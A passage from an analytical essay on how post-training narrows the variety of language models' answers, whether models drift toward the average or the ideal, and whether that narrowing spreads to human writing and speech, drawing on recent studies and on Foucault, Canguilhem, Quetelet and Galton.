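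Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the lost variety on a test of following precise instructions, such as limits on length or format. It accounted for 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on a set of programming problems called MBPP, and less than 10% on another called HumanEval. (The averages in the paper's table imply about 62% for MBPP, so the 38% may be the share due to lost errors.) Engineers who regard the loss of variety as quality control are therefore largely right about HumanEval, where most of the variety lost was among wrong answers, but largely wrong about the instruction-following test.

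Varied correct answers are useful when a developer asks a model the same question many times and takes the most common answer. On school mathematics, this method raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the Think model's by only 0.4 points. The gain was small partly because the Think model was already right 93% of the time, and partly because 16 nearly identical solutions contain little more information than one.

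No program can check a story, so for fiction Karouzos and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judge the stories. The effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in both finished assistants, a loss of about 63%. But the judge preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons.

A judge who compares two stories at a time cannot notice repetition across many stories, even if fifty of them are about a lighthouse. Preference data have the same limitation, because a rater sees one pair of answers and not the thousand others the model would give. The base model is also easy to beat. The Instruct model already won 93% of comparisons against it after SFT, and the later stages raised this to 97% while removing about a quarter of the remaining variety. A score so close to 100% has little room to rise, so it is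 unclear whether the stories improved enough to justify that loss.

There is no agreed set of errors to remove on contested topics. The Think model lost 78% of its variety on one set of such questions. Its answers still contradicted one another fairly often, which could mean that it expressed different views or that it was incoherent. The Instruct model's answers contradicted one another less, so its positions had become more uniform as well as its wording. Karouzos and colleagues say that their measures can detect such a loss but cannot identify whose views have disappeared.

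### When imitation makes a model too varied

Skobelev and colleagues found that imitating human answers through SFT does not always narrow a model. In their programming test, it made the two Gemma models more varied and reduced variety in the two Qwen models, which had started out more varied than human programmers.

Small datasets, by contrast, can make a model's answers too uniform. Suppose that half of a population answers "yes" to a survey question and half "no", so that two people picked at random agree 50% of the time. A sample of ten respondents may happen to include seven who said "yes". If a model trained on that sample copies its proportions, two of the model's answers will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The result is the same if seven said "no". Errors in either direction therefore reduce diversity within a model, even though they cancel out across many such models. However,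 a model that starts with its answers spread too widely and learns only a little will still be too varied.

In practice, the first effect was sometimes large. One Qwen model's answers to an American opinion survey were initially almost as varied as people's. After the model was fine-tuned on a small number of responses, two of its answers matched 2.2 times as often as two people's, and its variety recovered only as the dataset grew. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, every model tested was within 10% of the human level on every survey.

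Survey answers are easy to imitate because they come from a fixed set of options. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) tried a similar remedy on a harder task, training models on human teachers' work by SFT and by DPO. The models' teaching generally became only slightly more varied. SFT on feedback about pupils' essays was an exception, but the model exaggerated the teachers' habit of asking questions, which appeared in 41.5% of its comments and 27% of theirs, and its vocabulary became less varied. Replacing machine-written examples with human ones may therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

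### A default that is hard to override

A model can lose the ability to give a different answer on request, as well as variety across repeated answers. A user who knows what they want may not mind that a model usually gives the same answer if it can give another when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training damages this ability, which they call steerability. They distinguish its loss from "default collapse", in which a model rarely expresses more than one perspective unless someone asks.

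Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each representing one end of a cultural scale, such as individualism against collectivism. They used six scales and trained separate copies of each model toward each end. All three models (GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 and a Gemma 4) went through SFT. GPT-4.1 mini also went through DPO, and the Llama model through RLHF. They left all questions about work and family out of training to see whether the effects would spread to those subjects.

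Default collapse came quickly, as one would expect when every example favours the same side. Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The loss of steerability is more surprising. At first, the models followed explicit instructions to answer from either perspective. With more training under SFT, DPO or RLHF, they increasingly gave the trained answer even when the prompt asked for the other one. This loss of steerability also spread to the topics of work and family and, later in training, to answers the models wrote in their own words.

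Steering a model toward a perspective might fail because the model can no longer tell which option fits that perspective, or because it can tell but does not comply. Dierking and colleagues asked the models to identify the matching option without endorsing it. In most cases where steering had failed, the models failed at identification too. The Llama models then received a small amount of further training on identification alone. Their success at both identification and steering rose from near zero to over 90%, while their default mostly stayed the same. The identification questions closely resembled the steering prompts, which may explain part of the improvement, but such a quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the other perspective hard to reach without erasing it.

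So a company could keep a default answer and still leave users free to ask for another. This resembles Canguilhem's distinction between living by a norm and being able to adopt a different one, although he was describing the health of organisms, which models don't have. The experiment was deliberately extreme. Companies train on a mixture of values, so it doesn't measure how much steerability a commercial assistant loses.

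Dierking and colleagues propose a way to prevent default collapse as well. The developer sets a target for how often each perspective should appear, and training charges the model for departing from it. At the optimum,

new share ∝ (share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−α) · (target share)^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the strength of the charge. If ordinary RLHF would express two views in the proportion 99 to 1, and the target is 50 to 50, an α of 0.5 gives about 91 to 9. Within each perspective, the mix of answers stays the same as under RLHF. In two preliminary tests, the method moved a model closer to its target on one cultural scale while training rewarded one side of another.

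### Choosing what a model copies

Human raters are at most partly to blame for the narrowing. On the Instruct route, most of the loss of diversity in stories and contested topics came before the developers used any preference data, and the two teachers whose answers reduced diversity the most were machines. Kouros, and Hua and Raley, could still be right that raters' ideas of a good answer have too much authority, but the loss of diversity is weak evidence for that claim.

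The critics can extend their argument to the choice of training examples. Someone chose the teacher models, which had been through post-training of their own, so the preferences of one company's raters may have reached Olmo 3 through answers it copied from that company's model. A developer can therefore pass on raters' standards without hiring any raters. The path was more direct in the early case of text-davinci-002, because OpenAI selected some of its examples by their scores.

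Preference training is the stage that most resembles Foucault's normalizing judgment, because it compares answers and ranks them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model copies a finished example, is closer to a sergeant's rifle drill, or to what Foucault briefly called normation.

The pattern of the loss is also hard for the critics to explain, since correction toward a standard should reduce diversity mainly in the respects that the standard covers. The Think model's first round of SFT trained it to copy two models known for their reasoning, and embedding distance then fell by at least 45% on all 15 tasks, including fiction. The developers may well have had a standard for good reasoning, but it is much less plausible that they also had one for stories and enforced it by copying two reasoning models.

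## Whether models move toward the average or toward an ideal

A model can lose variety by settling on what most people do or on what people think they ought to do. Diversity scores fall in both cases, so they cannot show which has happened. The difference matters to anyone who calls the narrowing "normalization", since Quetelet admired the average and Galton wanted people to rise above it. To see which way a model has moved, researchers have to compare its answers with a record of what people did and, separately, with a standard for what they should have done.

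### Predicting how people play games

Economic games provide both an average and an ideal, because researchers have recorded many people's choices and game theory defines rational play. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 open base models with assistants from the same developers on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games.

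In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value with every round. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can leave for another partner. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale describes products of varying quality to a buyer, 20 times in a row. The remaining games have fixed payoffs. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

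Each model received the rules, the person's role and everything that had happened before the choice. The researchers then recorded the probability that the model gave to each permitted next word, such as "accept" or "reject", and correlated these probabilities with what people had chosen. They left out pairs in which neither model predicted people's choices even moderately well, or in which one gave too much probability to words that were not permitted answers. Base models had the higher correlation in 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons.

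| Decisions | Base model predicts better | Assistant predicts better |
|---|---|---|
| All repeated games | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

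Prompt format does not explain the result, since base models still won five comparisons to one when both models in a pair received identical plain text. When the prompt asked for a prediction of what a human would do, base models won 105 to 3. The p-values somewhat overstate the certainty because related models are not independent, and 97 of the 235 comparisons come from Alibaba's Qwen family. However, base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families.

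Shapira and colleagues call assistants "normative" mainly because of the last two rows of the table. Assistants did better than base models on 2,416 games played only once and on 1,001 choices between lotteries, which would be unexpected if post-training had simply damaged the models' knowledge of people. For the one-shot games, the researchers calculated the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. People's choices correlated with it at 0.62, the assistants' predictions at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28. The researchers conclude that post-training moves a model toward how people are supposed to play. This improves predictions of simple decisions, where people stay fairly close to theory, and worsens them once players begin to bluff, retaliate and build reputations.

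However, "normative" covers two different standards in this argument. Shapira and colleagues attribute the shift to raters, who approve of cooperative and fair answers, but they measure it by closeness to the Nash equilibrium, which assumes self-interest. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, so a model that had learned fairness from its raters should have moved away from it. The evidence fits a textbook standard better, and the researchers themselves suggest that one-shot games are so common in training text that post-training may reinforce the textbook answer.

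The base models' success in later rounds might also have little to do with norms. From the second round on, the transcript usually includes the same person's earlier choices. A base model, which has learned only to continue texts, may be better at picking up how this person plays. Post-training could weaken that skill without moving the model toward any ideal. Shapira and colleagues leave open which feature of repeated play gives base models their advantage.

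The study is also weak evidence about the text that a model generates. Correlation doesn't measure the overall level of the predictions. Suppose people accept an offer 70%, 80% and 90% of the time in three situations, and a model gives "accept" probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%. The correlation is perfect, but if the model played the game itself, it would usually refuse. A model's description of a distribution can also differ widely from the samples it produces. GPT-4o could describe a distribution but not sample from it, and Jang and colleagues warn that this failure carries over into every total that researchers calculate from simulated survey respondents. Choosing between two permitted words is also very different from writing a story, where nobody has listed the options.

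### Asking a model for a typical number

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) examined the answers that models give. In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, they propose that when a model picks one case out of many, the choice depends partly on what is common and partly on what is good. They took the idea from a 2017 study of people by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe, *Normality: Part descriptive, part prescriptive*. Bear and Knobe found that people's sense of a normal amount of something, such as television, tends to fall between what they think is average and what they think is ideal. Similarly, the teacher people think of as typical is one who teaches fairly well.

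Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" to separate the influence of the average from that of the ideal. They gave GPT-4 a list of the hours that 100 people spent on it, about 45 on average, with a grade beside each number. In one version more hours earned better grades, in another fewer hours did, and in a control the best grades went to hours near the average. They asked GPT-4 for a sample number of hours 100 times per version.

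GPT-4 correctly gave the average as about 45 hours in every version. But its samples averaged 46.7 hours when the grades favored more hours and 36.5 when they favored fewer, against 45.0 in the control. Random grades or no grades produced no significant shift. The shift also appeared with ten other wordings of the request, including one that told the model to make sure the sample followed the distribution.

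The versions differed in their medical advice as well as their grades. In the version where less was better, doctors called glubbing safe "for a few minutes every week" and warned of serious risks beyond that. This may be why the downward shift was about five times as large as the upward one. Either way, a statement about what people should do affected GPT-4's answer about what they did.

The samples shifted toward the ideal and were also less spread out than the hours on the list. The list had a standard deviation of 15, while the samples' standard deviation ranged from about 6 to 12 in reworded versions of the experiment.

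The researchers then turned to 500 real quantities, such as how many sugary drinks a person has in a week. They asked each model separately for the average, the ideal and a sample. The pull toward the ideal is

pull = (average − sample) / (average − ideal)

which is 0 when the sample equals the average and 1 when it equals the ideal. One set of answers for sugary drinks was 8.6 on average, 0 ideally and 3.5 as a sample, a pull of 0.59. Of the 444 quantities for which GPT-4 gave usable answers and different values for average and ideal, 304 had a sample on the ideal side of the average. By chance it would have been about 222.

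Five of the models were available both before and after post-training. The table gives the share of samples on the ideal side.

| Model | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 73% | 78% |

Post-training increased the share in every case, by 3 to 11 percentage points, but four of the five base models were already well above 50%. If the measure is sound, raters did not create most of the effect. It could come from ordinary writing, since much of what people publish about sugary drinks recommends drinking fewer of them.

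The measure may be unreliable, though. Sivaprasad and colleagues also list answers at a temperature of zero for 40 quantities from an earlier experiment on people, and all 40 answers are between 2 and 4. The answer for a person's daily calories is 4, although the listed average is 2,500 and the ideal is 2,000. The answer for how many times a person checks a phone in a day is 3, against an average of 80. Many of the quantities are bad habits with an ideal of zero, so almost any small number counts as a move toward the ideal. A program that answered 3 to every question would land on the ideal side for 24 of the 33 quantities whose average and ideal differ, or 73%, which is a higher share than GPT-4's in the main experiment.

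The same habit may affect the main results, which used a higher temperature. It does not affect the glubbing experiment, where the answers were far from 3, so that experiment is better evidence for the theory.

The researchers also had GPT-4 rate descriptions of teachers, dogs, hospitals and so on for how average, how ideal and how prototypical they were. In 39 of 46 cases, the prototype rating fell on the ideal side of the average rating. But for six of the eight concepts, the mean prototype rating was higher than both the mean average rating and the mean ideal rating, whereas a mixture of the two would fall between them. One of the three questions used for the prototype rating was whether the description was a "good example", and the word "good" may have raised the scores.

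They warn that a model's ideals may not match people's, citing a correlation of −0.02 between models and people. The concern is reasonable, although this figure compares how strongly each sample was pulled toward an ideal, not the ideals themselves. When GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms, 26 estimates fell on the ideal side of its own average, which usually meant a faster recovery. A hospital that used these estimates to plan its beds would have too few, because patients would stay longer than predicted.

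These models date from 2024 or earlier. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) covers newer ones but asks for the two kinds of judgement separately. For each scenario, a model answers "equal" or "not equal" twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. On criminal justice, Claude Opus 4.6 described things as equal in 5% of scenarios and said they ought to be equal in all of them. On hiring, GPT-5.5 described all 150 scenarios as equal but said that 66 ought not to be. Current models can therefore give different answers to the two questions. These verdicts do not test whether the models still mix the two when a user asks only for an example.

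### Perfect spelling

In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Alexandre Kabbach argues that assistants such as ChatGPT do not aim at the average person. Kabbach starts from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine could show intelligence by passing for a human in a written conversation. Turing said he wanted only "a *mediocre* brain", and he expected a successful machine to make deliberate mistakes, because people make them.

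Kabbach's main example is spelling. In one study of language and graduate-admission tests, only 10.7% of essays by native English speakers had no spelling mistakes. Perfect spelling is therefore a standard that few people meet, though nearly everyone accepts it. In practical versions of Turing's test, it has helped judges to identify the machines. Judges at a 1991 contest also repeatedly mistook a woman for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

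Kabbach calls a system that aims at correct and exceptional behaviour "artificial smartness", as distinct from the artificial intelligence Turing had in mind. Companies build artificially smart systems because customers will pay for them and spelling mistakes cost money, but the technology doesn't require this. A company that wanted a chatbot to pass unnoticed in an online forum would need to train it to make the same mistakes as ordinary people, and as often.

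Some studies have found that people cannot tell GPT-4 from a human, which seems to count against Kabbach. Kabbach replies that correct and normal behaviour differ in some areas and coincide in others, so a judge who never raises a topic where they differ will not notice anything. The reply is fair, but it limits the argument to matters that have a correct answer. An ideal of correctness can explain why assistants all spell "accommodate" the same way, but not why so many of their characters have the same name, since there is no correct name for a heroine.

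### Usual in every part and rare as a whole

Spelling also shows that the usual and the ideal are less opposed than they seem, because the correct spelling of a word is nearly always the most common one. Someone who always chose the most common spelling would write an essay with no spelling mistakes, which few people do. A writer who spells each word correctly 99% of the time will get every word right in only about 5% of 300-word essays.

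The same arithmetic applies to anything made of many parts. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The single most likely sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. Yet its probability is less than one in a billion trillion, and nearly all real sequences have between 45 and 75 heads. Now suppose a story involves 100 choices, and at each one 60% of authors take the obvious option. The most likely story takes the obvious option every time, and hardly any author would write it. A reader would find each part of it familiar but might still feel that no person writes like that.

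Similarly, an average across many measurements may describe no actual person. In 1952 Gilbert Daniels, a researcher for the United States Air Force, published a study of 4,063 airmen and ten body measurements that mattered for the fit of clothing. He counted a man as average on a measurement if he fell within a band around the mean that held roughly a quarter of the men. None of the men was average on all ten, so a uniform cut for Quetelet's ideal type would have fitted none of them exactly. If the measurements were unrelated, a man would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being average on all ten. Body measurements are related, since tall men tend to have long arms, but not closely enough to produce a single average man in this group.

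The difference between a mode and a mean matters, though, when there are several peaks. In another version of the glubbing experiment, the hours clustered around 35 and 65, and their mean was about 45, which few people on the list would have glubbed. A model that always gave the mode would give 35, one that always gave the mean would give 45, and one that copied the list would give a mixture. GPT-4's samples in the control averaged 45, which fits either giving the mean or copying the list. Most writing has no mean, since a story halfway between one about a river and one about a thief would be a third story, and might be a very odd one.

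Even "the most likely text" is ambiguous. Rios-Sialer lists the mean, the median, the mode and the greedy path (the text produced by taking the most likely token at every step) as different ways to describe what is usual for a model. Suppose a model begins a story with "The" 60% of the time and with "Once" 40% of the time. After "Once" it always writes "upon", while after "The" it has many options, none with a probability above 30%. The greedy path starts with "The", but the most likely two-word opening is "Once upon", which has a probability of 40%. Any two-word opening that starts with "The" has a probability of at most 18%.

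Two accounts of the narrowing are compatible, though they appear to conflict. Zhang and colleagues describe a typicality bias that pulls a model toward familiar text, whereas Kabbach describes the model as moving toward the exceptional. A model that makes the familiar choice at every step can produce text that is exceptional as a whole, with no misspellings, clumsy sentences or gaps in the argument. Similarly, Galton found his composite photographs better-looking than the faces that went into them. So the high quality of an assistant's prose does not show that training moved it away from the usual.

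### Quetelet, Galton or a norm made frequent

Quetelet's average man best describes model outputs when a question has no correct answer and one answer is slightly more popular than the others. Models that call time a river, or name the oak when asked for a tree, have converged on an answer that was already common. Preference training at a low β also treats a minority's answers much as Quetelet treated differences between soldiers, as measurement errors.

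The comparison fails when a model's most common answer is rare among people. A model drawn toward the average of human fiction would not often use the name Elara, which almost never appears in contemporary novels.

Galton's ideal suits spelling, programming and examinations, where developers want results far above the average. It also suits the reward model's single score, which ranks answers from worse to better, as Galton ranked people. But Galton thought excellence was rare and hoped exceptional individuals would found new types, whereas post-training makes one kind of good answer routine. A judge nearly always preferred the Olmo 3 assistants' stories to the base model's, although the assistants' stories were much more like one another.

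Canguilhem's example of compulsory schooling points to a third possibility, in which people choose a norm and then make it frequent. Post-training often works in this order. Developers decide that an assistant should decline certain requests or answer in a certain tone, and after training it usually does. The experiment by Dierking and colleagues is the clearest case, because they chose one side of a cultural scale before training and the models soon took that side by default. The assistants' shift toward the Nash equilibrium may be another example, in which textbooks spread the norm as schools did in Canguilhem's.

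Someone who studied only the finished assistants could not tell whether they had moved toward an ideal or toward an average, because in both cases their usual answer would match the standard. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs the base model's answers, people's answers and a record of what the developers asked for. Outsiders rarely have all three for a commercial assistant.

The lighthouse does not fit any of these patterns. It is uncommon in published fiction, no one regards it as the ideal setting, and there is no sign that a developer chose it. Canguilhem's domestic animals are a closer comparison, because their anomalies are frequent for reasons unrelated to being normal.

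Hacking wrote that the word "normal" has a way of "whispering in your ear that what is normal is also all right". The glubbing experiment showed the reverse, with GPT-4 presenting what was all right as normal. If a user asks how long people usually take to recover and the answer leans toward the ideal, the user may mistake it for the average. By Canguilhem's argument, even the true average would not show how long recovery ought to take.

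### How far the comparison with illness goes

In the game study, assistants predicted people well in the first round and in textbook games, but fell behind as each game developed a history. This pattern can be compared with Canguilhem's view of illness, in which the sick live by norms that work only while little changes.

The analogy draws attention to steerability, which a diversity score doesn't measure. A model that gives one answer by default but can readily give others is better than a model with two fixed answers, although the second would score higher for diversity.

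The analogy does not extend to why a narrow range is bad. For Canguilhem, a sick animal is worse off by its own norms. A language model's answers are too narrow only by the standards of the people who use or study it, and those standards depend on the task. A model that can write in only one style is a poor assistant for a novelist but may write safety labels well.

The base model does not correspond to a healthy body either, because many answers in its wider range are mistakes or stray text. When Canguilhem's patients recover, they set new norms for themselves. A narrowed model regains its range when a user rewords the request or an engineer retrains it, so the capacity to set new norms belongs to those people.

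## Whether the narrowing reaches the people who use the models

Foucault's normalizing power acts on people, so a repetitive model could at most be one of its instruments. If users go on writing, speaking and thinking as before, the critics have little to worry about, however similar the model's answers are. Since 2023, researchers have tested this mostly by giving some writers a model and comparing their work with that of writers who had none.

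### Texts written with a model's help

Padmakumar and He hired 38 freelance writers for *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023). The writers produced 300 short essays on questions such as what students most need to learn at school. They wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with the base model GPT-3 and a third with the preference-trained InstructGPT. When a writer pressed the tab key, the model offered five ways to continue. About a third of the characters in the assisted essays came from the model.

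The researchers reduced each essay to its key points and measured how much the wording of those points overlapped between essays on the same topic. The overlap was 0.154 for writers working alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT, and only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. Writers relied on the two models about equally, so the most likely explanation for the difference is that InstructGPT's suggestions were less varied. The experiment comes close to showing that preference training affects what users write, although InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. But the passages that people typed themselves were not measurably less varied.

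Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories and let some of them request ideas from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories. Those by writers who could request up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, which mainly meant how publishable they seemed. The least inventive writers gained most. The stories also became more alike, by 0.9 points on a 100-point scale with one idea and 0.7 with up to five. These increases are about a tenth of the range among unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from the tool while readers get a narrower choice of stories.

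How similar people's texts become depends on what they leave to the model. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone, then another with ChatGPT on a second day under one of three sets of rules. The table shows each story's average similarity to the others in its group, first by embedding and then by genre.

| How students wrote the story | Similarity of stories | Similarity of genres | Genres per story |
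|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.647 | 0.532 | 3.45 |
| Student plans, AI drafts and edits | 0.710 | 0.533 | 3.55 |
| Student and AI share every step | 0.743 | 0.527 | 3.76 |
| AI does everything, student approves | 0.779 | 0.592 | 4.07 |

Everyone wrote without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with the top row. Hosanagar and Ahn randomly assigned students to the conditions in the other three rows, so the differences between those are more reliable. Students who planned their own stories covered as wide a range of genres as before, so their stories probably grew more alike because ChatGPT wrote the prose. When ChatGPT also supplied the ideas, the genres converged too, although each story mixed more genres than an unaided one.

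*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that in most research, a person has been in charge of the writing and AI has made suggestions. If Hosanagar and Ahn's results apply more widely, those studies understate the effect of letting the model lead.

AI can also make a set of texts more varied. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compares 6,875 student essays in five conditions on six structural features. AI improved the essays and made them more alike on some features, but more varied in how many perspectives they considered and how they moved between abstract and concrete. With a more specific prompt, the same model increased variety in depth of argument instead of reducing it. The researchers leave real conversations between students and AI to future work, so their results concern AI's effect on essays.

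Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found no effect of AI access on how similar students' essays were. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. About 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. A detector attributed 6.6% of the text to AI in the group without access and 22 percentage points more in the group with it. But average similarity between essays was 0.788 without access and only 0.003 higher with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

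Contractor and Reyes suggest that open-ended essay questions leave room for many good answers, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Padmakumar and He's questions were open-ended too. A more important reason may be that all students with the same subject received the same introductory reading, which would have made their essays similar to begin with. Students also used ChatGPT mainly to explain concepts, and only 29% of those with access asked it to draft anything.

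### After the tool is taken away

To find out whether a writing tool has changed a writer, researchers have to take the tool away and ask for more writing. A writer can keep the tool's suggestions in a finished essay without having changed.

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 students who did creative tasks every day for a week, such as thinking of unusual uses for a household object. Half used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6, and everyone worked without it on days 7 and 30. The former ChatGPT users were by then no more creative than the others, but their ideas were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.39 against 0.33 on day 30. The two groups had started out almost equal.

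If this holds up, the sameness a tool produces in people's work can outlast the tool's benefits. But the evidence is thin. Each group had about 30 people, and the test on day 30 covered only one object, a sponge. The average for students who never used ChatGPT ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 depending on the day's task, so a gap of 0.06 is modest.

Contractor and Reyes brought their students back after a week to write a second essay without AI. They found no difference in similarity between the group that had earlier been allowed to use AI and the group that had not, and the detector attributed almost the same amount of text to AI in both. Students who had been allowed to use AI still did better on a knowledge test, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The similarity result may be compatible with Liu's, since these students had used AI for half an hour and Liu's had used it for five days.

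### Words that pass into speech

Language models now contribute to a good deal of published writing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gathers several estimates. Models processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. By September of that year, they had modified an estimated 22% of the content in computer science papers and 9% in mathematics papers. Liapis and Panagopoulos add that about 14% of the text of United Nations press releases was AI-assisted by late 2024.

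*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that research abstracts now carry weaker signs of their authors' native languages than they did before language models. When the researchers had a model rewrite every abstract, the signs weakened much further. They treat this as an upper bound on the effect, because few authors have a model rewrite a whole abstract.

Unscripted speech is better evidence of a change in people than writing is, because an author can paste in a model's paragraph without adopting its style. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), a study they have since extended to April 2026, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues searched 737,083 hours of podcast conversation for words that ChatGPT favours when it edits human writing, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous".

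The researchers estimated how often people would have used each word if ChatGPT had never come out. They based the estimate on a mix of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted to match the word's popularity before the release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcasts than estimated, with an uncertainty range of 22% to 63%. The rise was about 30% in podcasts on education and business and only 9% in a general sample, and there was no rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common.

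Smaller studies partly agree. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, examined 1,000 talks at machine learning conferences and found that words typical of language models had become more frequent. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports a moderate rise in such words in unscripted English, but no significant rise for "delve". Its researchers had no estimate of how usage would have changed without language models, and they suggest that models may have amplified words already spreading.

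There is some evidence that raters' preferences have influenced people's use of these words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites two studies that link the models' overuse of them to learning from human feedback. But the spread of a word does not necessarily make language less varied. Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in the words that ChatGPT avoids, and if people start to use a rare word more often, their word use may even become more evenly distributed.

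An experiment with 496 people suggests how the words spread. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had told to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. People copy one another's words to a similar degree in conversation, but millions of people talk to the same few models, so a model's word choices can spread more widely than any one speaker's.

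### Language, perspective and reasoning

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that people who rely on the same few models may come to write, see the world and reason in more similar ways. Their evidence is strongest for language and weakest for reasoning.

On language, they cite falling stylistic variety on Reddit and in scientific writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises the analysis behind part of this claim. The analysis covers 880,000 texts and finds that language models keep the core content but make the writing more uniform and less complex. These findings are about text, some of which models wrote or revised.

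The argument about perspective relies partly on an experiment in which people wrote with a model that researchers had set to favour one view of social media. In a later survey, the writers' answers moved toward the view the model favoured. This is good evidence that a writing assistant can influence opinions, but not that it makes them converge. Two assistants with opposite slants would push their users apart, so convergence would require most assistants to lean the same way.

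The evidence on reasoning mostly concerns the ideas people produce. People who brainstorm with ChatGPT produce more ideas than people working alone, but different users' ideas are more alike. In the review's example of a difference in reasoning, children of the Menominee, a Native American people, often grouped animals by shared habitat, whereas European-American children tended to group them by biological category. The review offers no evidence that using a chatbot leads people to abandon one such method for another. Sourati and colleagues suggest that users may come to regard a model's step-by-step explanations as the correct form of reasoning, but this is conjecture, and they acknowledge that long-term studies are lacking.

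### Publishing what is usual or what is good

Narrowed text could also affect people who never open a chatbot, because they read what others publish. Later models also learn from that published text. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) studies this loop with n-gram models, simple programs that choose each word based only on the previous few. The programs learn from a public collection of text, add new text to it, and then learn from it again.

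Words can disappear from the collection even if nobody selects against them. If a word makes up a share p of the text, a new batch of M words will omit it with probability (1 − p)^M. In a batch of 10,000 words, a word that usually occurs once in 1,000 is almost certain to appear, but one that occurs once in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being left out. Rare words keep their share on average, since some gain by luck what others lose. But if each batch replaces the whole collection, a word missing from one batch cannot return. Riis calls this drift, and like the sameness in the town with one bakery, it requires no standard.

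Riis then lets the programs look several words ahead and compares two rules for what gets published. The "descriptive" rule publishes whatever the programs typically generate, while the "normative" rule favours quality, correctness or novelty. Riis proves that descriptive publication leads to a "shallow" collection, in which a reader who remembers a long stretch of text can predict the next word no better than one who remembers only the last few words. Normative publication can preserve longer patterns indefinitely.

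A program that remembers only two words cannot keep the fourth line of a poem in rhyme with the first. If editors print whatever poems are typical (the descriptive rule), rhymes will gradually vanish from print and later poets will have none to learn from, whereas rhyme survives if editors insist on it (the normative rule). In Riis's numerical example, a measure of this longer-range structure fell to almost zero under the descriptive rule and settled at 2.57 bits under the normative one, out of a theoretical maximum of 4.64.

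In this model, a statistical norm makes public text poorer, while a prescriptive norm can keep it rich. This counts against the view that every standard threatens diversity, but rich text in this sense is not necessarily varied. Editors who required the same rhyme scheme in every poem would preserve long-range structure but print very similar poems. When Riis ran the loop on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, a filter that favoured continuations the program could sustain made the text more repetitive.

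The proof also holds only for standards that require something a program with a short memory cannot produce. Riis accepts that, in open-ended prose, selection may reinforce what editors and readers already like. If raters have a typicality bias, a rule meant to reward quality will partly reward typical writing, which makes the two kinds of publication hard to separate. Language models are far more complex than n-gram programs, so the results describe a mechanism but do not predict what will happen to the web.

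### Whether anyone is held to the model's standard

Normalizing power requires that someone compare people with a standard and correct them toward it, and that they come to judge themselves by it. Influence alone is not enough. The best candidate for such a standard is the standard language that schools enforce, which is much older than language models. Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) explain in *Versteasch du mi?* that mass schooling and literacy produced the large body of uniform text from which models learn, and that models work best in standard varieties.

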